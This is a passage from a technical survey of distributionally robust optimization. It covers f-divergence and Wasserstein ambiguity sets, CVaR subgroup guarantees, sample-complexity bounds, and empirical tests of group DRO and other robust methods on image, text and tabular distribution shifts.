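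With other losses, the two methods can select different functions. Suppose one function has loss 0.3 everywhere and another has loss 1 on a fifth of the data and 0 elsewhere. ERM selects the second, whose mean loss is 0.2. At $\rho=0.5$, the second function's robust risk is $0.2+0.4=0.6$, while the first's is still 0.3, so DRO selects the first.

### Why coverage fails, and the dual that replaces it

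The coverage argument fails here because every distribution in the ball around $P_n$ puts all its mass on the training points, which have probability zero under $P$ if $P$ has a density. Zeng and Lam suggest centring the ball on a smoothed density estimate instead, which introduces a smoothing error.

To keep $P_n$ as the centre, a proof must show that the robust risks around $P_n$ and $P$ are close even though neither distribution lies in the other's ball. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this with a dual formula that holds for any centre:

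$$R_\rho(P,f)=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[(f-\eta)_+^{k_*}]\big)^{1/k_*}\Big\},\qquad c=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k},\quad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Here $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero, so only losses above the threshold $\eta$ count. Hölder's inequality proves one direction. For any $\eta$ and any $Q$ in the ball,

$$R(Q,f)=\eta+\mathbb{E}_P[r(f-\eta)]\le\eta+\big(\mathbb{E}_P[r^k]\big)^{1/k}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[(f-\eta)_+^{k_*}]\big)^{1/k_*},$$

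and the first factor is at most $c$. At the best threshold, some $Q$ attains equality. In the 5% example the best threshold is about −0.17, and the formula again gives 0.268.

The sample enters only through the average of $(f-\eta)_+^{k_*}$. A proof can therefore use uniform convergence over pairs $(\eta,f)$ instead of coverage, much as Lee and Raginsky's proof uses pairs $(\lambda,f)$ for Wasserstein balls.

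### Guarantees for every large enough subgroup

A larger $k$ restricts high density ratios more severely. In the limiting case the ball contains all $Q$ with $r\le1/\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the robust risk is the conditional value-at-risk,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P,f)=\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[(f-\eta)_+]\Big\},$$

which is the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. The condition $r\le1/\alpha$ holds exactly when $P=\alpha Q+(1-\alpha)Q'$ for some distribution $Q'$. If the conditional value-at-risk is at most $\tau$, then no subgroup that makes up a share of at least $\alpha$ of the source has an average loss above $\tau$. Nobody has to name the subgroups or record who belongs to them.

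Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this by estimating a mean from a mixture of two groups. Suppose the loss is squared error, and 90% of the data are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and 10% from one with mean 10, both with variance 1. At $\alpha=1$ the best estimate is the overall mean, 1. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the estimate moves to 5, which minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, even though the learner never sees the group labels.

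The guarantee also covers subgroups that nobody would care about, such as the set of all examples the model gets wrong. A classifier with 5% error has 50% error on the worst tenth of the data and 100% on the worst twentieth. Random label noise makes this worse. If one label in ten is wrong, even the correct rule has 100% error on the mislabelled examples, which make up 10% of the data.

A chi-square ball can cover the same subgroups. If $r\le1/\alpha$, then $\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]\le1/\alpha$, so the divergence is at most $\frac12(1/\alpha-1)$. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) proves coverage at a much larger radius. For $\alpha=0.1$, its radius is 40.5 in the present units, compared with 4.5 here. Its proof assumes that $|r-1|$ is at most $1/\alpha-1$, which is true for minorities but can fail for groups larger than half the population. Even the smallest sufficient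 ball contains many distributions besides the subgroups, as the 5% classifier shows.

| smallest share α to protect | error on the worst such subgroup | chi-square radius needed | worst-case error over that ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.5 | 27% |
| 20% | 25% | 2 | 49% |
| 10% | 50% | 4.5 | 70% |
| 5% | 100% | 9.5 | 100% |

### One expansion, two kinds of radius

For chi-square balls around a sample, the robust risk is often just the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Give example $i$ the weight $(1+u_i)/n$. The changes $u_i$ sum to zero, and the ball requires $\frac1n\sum_iu_i^2\le2\rho$. With $\bar f$ for the mean loss and $s$ for its standard deviation on the sample, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

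$$\frac1n\sum_i(1+u_i)f(z_i)=\bar f+\frac1n\sum_iu_i\big(f(z_i)-\bar f\big)\le\bar f+\sqrt{2\rho}\,s.$$

Equality requires $u_i=\sqrt{2\rho}\,(f(z_i)-\bar f)/s$. These give valid weights if no $u_i$ is below −1, that is, if no loss is more than $s/\sqrt{2\rho}$ below the mean. On a sample with 5% errors and $\rho=0.5$, the losses of correctly classified examples are 0.05 below the mean, within the limit of 0.218, so the formula is exact. With the same $\rho$ and 60% errors, those losses are 0.6 below the mean, beyond the limit of 0.49, and the formula would give an impossible error rate of 1.09.

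The expansion has two uses, with very different radii. In the first, the radius is $a/n$ for a constant $a$, and the ball protects against sampling error. The second term becomes $\sqrt{2a}\,s/\sqrt n$, a multiple of the standard error, and $a=1.92$ gives the usual 1.96 standard errors. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) proves that, for smooth f-divergences, the range of means over a suitable ball of this kind is an asymptotically exact confidence interval for the mean under $P$. Kuhn and colleagues describe the underlying theory, empirical likelihood, which Owen introduced in 1988. The intervals are typically asymmetric, unlike those from the central limit theorem.

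A ball that misses $P$ can still give a correct interval, because the interval only has to contain one number, the mean loss. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested this on a newsvendor problem with 30 observations of demand, using a Kullback–Leibler-type divergence. With 20 possible demand values, a ball needs a radius of 0.50 to contain $P$ with about 95% probability. The resulting interval contained the true mean loss in all 1,000 runs, so it was much too wide. With a radius of 0.064, calibrated for the mean loss alone, the interval contained the true value in close to 95% of runs.

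Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use the shrinking ball to choose a function. With high probability, the solution satisfies

$$R(P,\hat f)\le\min_{f\in F}\Big\{R(P,f)+2\sqrt{\frac{2a\,\mathrm{Var}_P(f)}{n}}\Big\}+\frac{Ca}{n}$$

for a constant $C$ that depends on the function class. If some function has nearly the lowest risk and a loss that hardly varies, the excess risk is of order $1/n$. In one of their examples, DRO attains order $\log n/n$ while ERM has order $1/\sqrt n$. DRO also keeps the optimisation problem convex whenever the loss is convex in the model's parameters, whereas adding the standard deviation directly can destroy convexity.

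A ball this small gives almost no protection against shift. At $n=1{,}000$ and $a=1.92$, the radius is 0.0019, so the ball covers only subgroups that make up at least 99.6% of the source. With the fixed radius used for shift, the term $\sqrt{2\rho}\,s$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. With 50 errors on 1,000 examples, the robust error rate is 6.4% at the shrinking radius and 26.8% at $\rho=0.5$.

### What a fixed radius costs in data

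For the fixed radius, Duchi and Namkoong's 2018 paper bounds the sampling error of the robust risk. If losses lie between 0 and $M\ge1$ and $n\ge\max(k,3)$, then for any one function, with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$,

$$|R_\rho(P_n,f)-R_\rho(P,f)|\le10\,c^2M\max\Big\{\frac{c}{c-1},2\Big\}\Big(\frac1k+\sqrt{t+2\log n}\Big)\,n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}.$$

Covering numbers extend this to a whole class, and the excess robust risk of the DRO solution then shrinks at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors. The rate is $n^{-1/2}$ for $k\ge2$ and $n^{-1/k_*}$ for smaller $k$. Duchi and Namkoong also prove lower bounds of the same order, so no method can guarantee a faster rate in $n$, even for the one-parameter losses $\theta z$ with data between −1 and 1.

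Rare events explain the slow rates. Suppose the loss is 1 on an event of probability $1/n$ and 0 elsewhere. About 37% of samples of size $n$ do not contain the event, and these cannot be distinguished from samples from a source on which it never happens. The ordinary risks of the two sources differ by only $1/n$. But a ball of order $k$ can raise the event's probability to roughly $n^{-1/k_*}$, so the learner's estimate of the robust risk must be off by about that much for one of the two sources. The table shows how much a ball with $\rho=0.5$ can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

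| order k | exponent k* | rate in n | worst-case probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | n^(−1/2) | 0.005% |
| 2 (chi-square) | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 0.5% |
| 1.1 | 11 | n^(−1/11) | 3.2% |
| limit k → 1 (Kullback–Leibler) | infinite | at best 1/log n | 5.1% |

Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that a Kullback–Leibler ball inflates a small probability $p$ to about $\rho/\log(1/p)$, but they leave open the exact learning rates for this ball. The limit of $1/\log n$ in the table follows from the rare-event argument.

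These rates describe the hardest source at each sample size. Duchi and Namkoong show that, for a fixed source, the learned parameters converge at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$ if the loss is smooth enough and the optimum is well identified. The constants in the finite-sample bound are also pessimistic. With a million examples, a chi-square ball, $\rho=0.5$, $M=1$ and 95% confidence, the bound for one function is 0.42, while the typical sampling error of the robust risk is about 0.0007 for the classifier with 5% error.

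### Rademacher bounds and a sharper answer for 0–1 loss

Covering numbers are infinite for some simple classes, such as the 0–1 losses of classifiers that assign label 1 to an interval. This gap motivates Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, a paper from the AAAI conference. They assume a bounded data space and upper semicontinuous losses between 0 and $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess robust risk is then at most

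$$2c\,\mathfrak R_n^{1/k_*}+\frac{3c^2M}{c-1}\Big(\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}\Big)^{1/(2k_*)},$$

where $\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher average of the functions $(f-\eta)_+^{k_*}$ over all $f\in F$ and all relevant thresholds.

The resulting rate, $n^{-1/(2k_*)}$, is slower than Duchi and Namkoong's for every $k$. For the chi-square ball it is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. The rate is slower because the proof takes the $k_*$-th root of a sampling error. A root enlarges a small error that much only when the quantity under it is near zero. In the 5% example, the average under the root is 0.095 at the best threshold, so the root only multiplies a small error by a constant.

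The intervals that motivate the paper do not meet its assumptions as stated, because the real line is unbounded and the loss is not upper semicontinuous at an interval's endpoints. Zhou and Liu also bound $\mathfrak R_n$ with the entropy integral $C(F)$, which is infinite for this class, so the intervals would need a different estimate. Where both bounds apply, Duchi and Namkoong's older bound is smaller. For the ten-parameter class used throughout, with a chi-square ball, $\rho=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, it falls below 1 at about 18 million examples, and Zhou and Liu's does so at about 210 million. In simulations with linear classifiers, Zhou and Liu found that test loss fell faster with $n$ for larger $k$. This fits their rate, but this kind of comparison cannot show whether the exponent is right.

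For 0–1 loss, Aigner-Horev and colleagues settle the question up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on $k$. They skip the dual and work directly with the formula for the worst-case error, which records how strongly the ball amplifies an error at each value of $p$. For a class with VC dimension $v$, an excess robust risk of $\varepsilon$ requires about

$$\big(v+\log(1/\delta)\big)\max\Big\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{\max(k_*,2)}}\Big\}$$

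examples, and ERM achieves this. For the chi-square ball, robustness therefore multiplies the usual requirement by about $1+\rho$ and leaves the exponent alone. At $\rho=0$ the formula gives the classical result, whereas the other two bounds go to infinity because $c-1$ goes to zero.

Robustness increases the required sample size by a larger factor when some classifier in the class makes no errors. In that case, the sample size grows like $1/\varepsilon$ without shift, but like $\rho/\varepsilon^2$ with a chi-square ball for small $\varepsilon$. A trained classifier with an error rate of 0.01% has a worst-case error rate of about 1% at $\rho=0.5$.

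### Which targets qualify

To use these bounds for domain adaptation, the target must have a density with respect to the source, and the ratio must satisfy $\mathbb{E}_P[r^k]\le1+k(k-1)\rho$. The robust risk then bounds the target risk. For the chi-square ball there is also a bound on excess risk. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the risks of $f$ on $P$ and on any distribution in the ball differ by at most $\sqrt{2\rho}\,\sigma(f)$, where $\sigma(f)$ is the standard deviation of the loss on the source. Hence

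$$R(Q,\hat f)-R(Q,f_Q^*)\le2\sqrt{2\rho}\,\sigma(f_Q^*)+\text{the excess robust risk of }\hat f.$$

This bound resembles Zeng and Lam's bound for Wasserstein balls under shift, but uses the variability of the best target function's loss instead of its Lipschitz constant.

The condition on $r$ is easy to meet in some problems and nearly impossible in others. For influenza, we assume that the distribution of symptoms given the disease stays the same.

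| source and target | orders k for which the divergence is finite | chi-square radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| influenza in 5% of patients, then in 30% | all | 0.66 |
| standard normal, then mean shifted by 0.5 | all finite k | 0.14 |
| the same shift in each of 100 independent coordinates | all finite k | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| normal with variance 1, then 2.5 | k below 1.67 | infinite |
| uniform on [0, 1], then on [0.3, 1.3] | none | infinite |

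Balls of smaller order contain more target distributions, but their bounds have slower rates. A bound on conditional value-at-risk does not cover even a slight shift in the mean of a normal distribution, because the shift makes the density ratio unbounded. The balls include a change in labelling only if the new labels sometimes occur in the source for the same inputs. If every source patient with a blood pressure of 135 has the label "healthy", no reweighting can produce a patient with that blood pressure and the label "ill".

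The method needs no target data, and Duchi and Namkoong describe it as importance weighting without a known target. A learner who has unlabelled target inputs and trusts the covariate shift assumption can estimate the actual weights, and so has less reason to guard against all the others. Choosing $k$ and $\rho$ without target data remains an open problem. One of Duchi and Namkoong's heuristics splits the training data into five groups by the value of the response, then picks the $k$ and $\rho$ that give the lowest held-out loss on the worst group.

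They also tested targets that are rare or absent in the source. They trained digit classifiers on handwritten images with a small share of typed ones, then measured the error on typed digits. The chi-square radius was 50, large enough to cover every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of the source.

| typed digits in training data | ERM error on typed digits | DRO error on typed digits |
|---|---|---|
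| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. Without any typed digits in training, DRO gained little overall and did worse than ERM on typed sixes, with an error rate of 38.4% against 35.6%.

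## What tests on trained models show

Duchi and Namkoong's digit experiment, which used a shift they designed, doesn't show whether DRO also helps in large networks or on naturally occurring shifts. Tests of both have given mixed results.

### Reweighting as a steeper loss

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that DRO with an f-divergence ball often yields the classifier that is best for the source distribution. For 0–1 loss, this follows from the monotone relation between ordinary and worst-case error described in the previous section. But practitioners train classifiers on smooth substitutes such as the logistic loss, for which DRO and ERM can produce different classifiers.

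Even then, if $F$ contains every measurable function, some DRO solution makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest error on $P$. Suppose 70% of the examples at some input have label 1 but the DRO predictor favours label 0. The examples with label 1 then have the higher loss, so the adversary gives each of them at least as much weight as the others, and label 1 still has at least 70% of the weight at that input. The best prediction against those weights is label 1, which contradicts the assumption.

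Real function classes are smaller. For them, Hu and colleagues show that DRO training amounts to ERM with a steeper loss. Take the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. In a Kullback–Leibler ball, the adversary weights each example in proportion to $e^{\text{loss}/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the radius. At the radius where $\lambda=1$, DRO has the same stationary points as ERM with the loss

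$$e^{\log(1+e^{-m})}=1+e^{-m}.$$

The slope at $m=-5$ is about twice the slope at $m=0$ with the logistic loss, but 148 times as large with the steeper loss. If the example at $m=-5$ has a wrong label, DRO fits many good examples less well in order to fit it.

DRO can still be useful despite this result, because ERM with a different loss can return a different classifier when the model class is limited, as the digit experiment showed. The result also explains why outliers are a problem. *DORO* (2021) modifies the worst-case risk for conditional value-at-risk and chi-square balls to reduce the influence of potential outliers, which improved accuracy and stability on large datasets. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting the adversary through assumptions about the structure of the shift.

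### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, restrict the adversary with groups that the user defines in advance. The source is a mixture of group distributions $P_g$, and the ambiguity set contains every other mixture of the same groups. A weighted average is largest when all the weight is on its largest term, so the robust risk is

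$$\max_q\sum_g q_g\,R(P_g,f)=\max_g R(P_g,f).$$

There is no radius to choose. The learner needs the group of each training example but not of the test examples.

The tests used three datasets in which a misleading cue usually predicts the label. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 examples. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictory pairs, so the rare group consists of pairs in which the implied sentence contains a negation. The image models were fine-tuned ResNet50 networks, and the sentence models were fine-tuned versions of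 the language model BERT. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

| training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| strong penalty on weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

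With standard training, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. It needed either a weight penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one or training that stopped after a few epochs. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped.

Regularisation makes ERM much worse on the rare groups, so comparing the two methods within a row exaggerates the benefit of DRO. Compared with the best ERM result in each column, early-stopped DRO improves worst-group accuracy by 26 percentage points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy is 1 to 4 points lower than that of standard ERM. The gains are large relative to this loss, but the tests measure performance on the same groups that the learner was told about.

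### When every training loss is zero

Standard training fails because a large network can fit every training example. Once all losses are near zero, any weighted average of them is also near zero, so ERM and DRO have the same minimisers. On CelebA, group DRO reached 100% training accuracy in every group, but only 41.1% test accuracy on blond men. The robust risk around the sample was close to zero, so nearly all the error was in the sampling term.

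For linear models, one can show that the two methods return not just equally good solutions but the same one. Let the prediction be $\theta\cdot x$ with more parameters than examples, and train with squared error by gradient descent from $\theta=0$. Each step adds a multiple of

$$\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\theta\cdot x_i)\,x_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. The weights change the coefficients, but $\theta$ always remains a combination $\sum_i a_ix_i$ of the training inputs. If training fits all $n$ labels exactly, the $n$ coefficients satisfy $n$ equations, which have only one solution when the inputs are linearly independent. So the weights affect the path but not the end point, provided that no weight goes to zero. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends this argument to wide networks, which behave almost linearly during training, and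 to weights that change over time and then settle at positive values.

Strong penalties and early stopping help because they keep the network from fitting every training example, so training has to favour some groups over others. Bounds that depend on each group's sample size correctly predict that smaller groups tend to have larger gaps between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues add a correction of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is tuned. On Waterbirds, this formula implies a gap at most 9 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. With a strong penalty, the measured gaps in accuracy were 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The theoretical constants are too large to give a useful estimate of the gap. For 56 examples, the sampling term is about 15 even for the ten-parameter class used throughout,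 although no loss exceeds 1.

### Robust overfitting in Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move the training points as well as reweight them, so zero training loss does not imply zero robust risk. But a large network can learn to fit the perturbed examples too. Shuang Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained image classifiers for 200 epochs and measured their accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images. This accuracy peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell as training continued. Researchers had already seen this effect, called robust overfitting, in ordinary adversarial training, which limits the perturbation of each image separately. Theorem 2 does not rule it out, because its sampling-error term for such a network is far larger than any possible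 error rate.

Their remedy adds a second step for the adversary. The ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q'$ for which some intermediate distribution $P''$ satisfies

$$W_p(P_n,P'')\le\rho\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{KL}(P''\,\|\,Q')\le\gamma.$$

The first condition allows for perturbations and the second for sampling error. In practice, the algorithm perturbs each image, with a penalty $\lambda$ that rises when the average perturbation exceeds the budget. It then gives more weight to the perturbed images with the highest losses. At $\gamma=0.1$, it can give the worst tenth of the images about 28% of the total weight.

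The table compares this method with Wasserstein DRO and ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| method | accuracy on clean images | robust accuracy, best epoch | robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| Wasserstein DRO with sampling protection | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |

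The new method loses less accuracy after its peak and finishes 2 points ahead of plain Wasserstein DRO. Plain Wasserstein DRO has the higher peak, though, so a user who can stop training at its best epoch gains nothing from the new method's extra protection. Finding that epoch requires held-out data, whereas the table uses the epoch with the highest test accuracy. The pattern was the same on a larger network, where the new method finished at 51.3% and plain Wasserstein DRO at 49.0%, but their peaks were 53.9% and 55.8%. On CIFAR-100, the new method finished 1 point ahead. Raising $\gamma$ reduces overfitting further but lowers accuracy on clean images, from 84.8% at $\gamma=0$ to 80.4% at $\gamma=0.2$.

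The method comes with a certificate. With probability at least

$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\Big(\frac4u\Big)^{m(u)},\qquad u=\Big(\frac{\rho}{\mathrm{diam}+1}\Big)^p,$$

the worst-case loss over the set is at least the risk on $P$ for every model, where $m(u)$ is the number of balls of radius $u$ needed to cover the data space. Shuang Liu and colleagues prove this by showing that the set contains $P$, so it is another coverage bound and depends heavily on the dimension. They argue that $m(u)$ is manageable because real images have few intrinsic dimensions, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But if the images filled a 26-dimensional unit cube, covering it at the radius used in the experiment would take about $10^{39}$ balls, and the certificate would need more than $10^{40}$ images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training.

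The training loss also differs from the quantity that the bound certifies. The set allows a probability mass of $1-e^{-\gamma}$, or 9.5% at $\gamma=0.1$, to move to the worst point anywhere in the data space, whereas the algorithm only reweights the perturbed training images. The experiments therefore support reweighting perturbed examples but do not test the bound.

### Tests on real tabular shifts

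DRO has done less well on real shifts than on adversarial perturbations, which are computed to hurt the model. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Jiashuo Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2026) studied natural shifts in tabular data. Its November 2024 revision covered five datasets and 60,000 configurations of DRO and of methods for imbalanced data. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and their performance varied strongly with the type of shift. The model class and the method of selecting hyperparameters mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

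*Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a set of slides by co-author Namkoong, gives more detail. In an analysis of 10,000 DRO models, using tree ensembles helped much more than any choice of ambiguity set. The tasks used US census data, for example to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with one state as the source and others as targets. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent between tasks, and DRO was unreliable even when judged by performance in the worst state.

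The bounds could not have predicted the advantage of trees, because they compare a trained model with the best function in its own class $F$, and switching from a linear model to trees changes $F$. Theorem 2 also does not apply to most tree ensembles, because their predictions jump at the splits.

The type of shift explains part of DRO's poor performance. In 80% of the 169 source-target pairs with a significant loss of accuracy, the loss came mainly from a change in the relation between inputs and labels. For example, models trained on data from California did badly in Puerto Rico because the data lacked a variable for language, which affects income differently in the two places. Adding that variable improved predictions in Puerto Rico.

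In principle, a ball of joint distributions covers such changes, but the worst case may not resemble them. Namkoong examined the worst-case distribution of a DRO model trained on data from California and found that even a model trained on Californian data had low accuracy on it. Training tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution of a Kullback–Leibler ball raised accuracy in the worst of 50 states but lowered overall accuracy a lot. Li and colleagues note that real shifts are often not in the worst-case direction. Letting the adversary change only a few variables can help, but in a test with Nebraska as the source and Louisiana as the target, the results depended heavily on which variables the user chose.

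Other studies of tabular data report similar results. In 2022, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt compared more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets and found that tree-based models performed well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which covers 15 classification tasks, concludes that improving accuracy on the source is likely to improve it on the target. It also suggests combining group DRO with better network architectures. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) uses a language model to represent table rows and includes five DRO methods in its tests. It uses adaptation on target data partly because earlier work had found DRO ineffective on real tabular shifts.

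### Group DRO on a pretrained model

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports more favourable results. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. It predicts a new row by comparing it with labelled rows from the user's data. In a simulation where two majority groups made up 90% of the training data, one such model, TabPFN-3, had an average test accuracy of about 66% across four groups, but only 31% in the worst group.

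Kim and colleagues keep the pretrained representation fixed and train only the 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model) that control how much attention a new row gives to each labelled row. They do not need group labels, because they cluster the representations within each class and apply group DRO to the clusters. In the simulation, the median share of attention that a minority row gave to its own group rose from 23% to 56%, while for majority rows it fell from 97% to 64%.

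On five tabular benchmarks, this method and a variant with a different ambiguity set had clearly higher average worst-group accuracy than the pretrained model and other robust methods that do not use group labels. Average worst-group accuracy also rose on census income data and with four other foundation models. The gains fit the explanation for why group DRO fails in fully trained networks, since training so few parameters makes it harder to fit every example, but Kim and colleagues did not test this interpretation.

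Estimating the groups by clustering weakens the formal guarantee. The error on the worst cluster bounds the error on every mixture of clusters, but a group within a cluster can have a higher error than the cluster as a whole. If 20% of a cluster comes from a minority group with 50% error and the rest of the cluster has no errors, the cluster's error is only 10%.

### Choosing the radius in practice

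Users must choose a radius for the ball, but few know how far the target will be from the source. The most common method is cross-validation, which splits the source data into parts, trains at several radii on all but one part, and keeps the radius with the lowest average loss on the part left out. Because the left-out data also come from $P$, cross-validation estimates which radius is best without shift. In the earlier example with all source data at 0 and all target data at 0.1, the steep loss is slightly lower on the source than the flat one. Cross-validation therefore selects a radius so small that DRO picks the steep loss, and the target risk is 0.60 instead of 0.25.

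For $p=1$, Lee and Raginsky's guarantee still holds at a radius chosen this way, but the ball may be too small to contain the target distribution.

With 0–1 loss and an f-divergence ball, choosing the radius by worst-case error on held-out source data does not help, because worst-case error rises with average error, so both measures select the same radius.

The bootstrap is used to choose a radius that gives a valid certificate rather than a low loss. The user draws $n$ examples from the sample with replacement, trains on them, and checks whether the minimised worst-case loss is at least the average loss on the examples not drawn, typically about 37% of the sample. After many repetitions, the user takes the smallest radius at which the check succeeds 95% of the time. The 95% is an estimate for the source distribution, not a proved probability for the given sample size.

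A small labelled sample from the target changes the situation. Suppose the user trains ten models, one of them with ERM and nine with DRO at different radii, and picks the one with the lowest average loss on $m$ target examples that played no part in training. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality applied to all ten models gives, with probability at least 95%,

$$R(Q,\hat f)\le\text{average loss on the target sample}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(10/0.05)}{2m}}.$$

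With 500 examples the margin is 0.073. It does not depend on dimension, a Lipschitz constant or an entropy integral. The guarantee holds whether or not the ball contains the target, because it comes from the target data and the ball only generates candidates. By the two-sided version of the same inequality, the chosen model's target risk is at most 0.155 above that of the best of the ten, so it cannot be much worse than ERM.

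Labelled samples from several groups can be used in a similar way. If the user picks the radius with the lowest loss on the worst group, the inequality covers every mixture of those groups, but the smallest group determines the margin. With four groups, ten models and 56 held-out examples in the smallest group, the margin is 0.24. Namkoong reports that the choice between average and worst-case validation matters a lot.

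Without target labels, the user can estimate the distance between the source and target input distributions, as in Lee and Raginsky's domain-adaptation theorem, or use outside knowledge to guess the shift. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that labels move with the inputs in the first case, and on the accuracy of the guess in the second.
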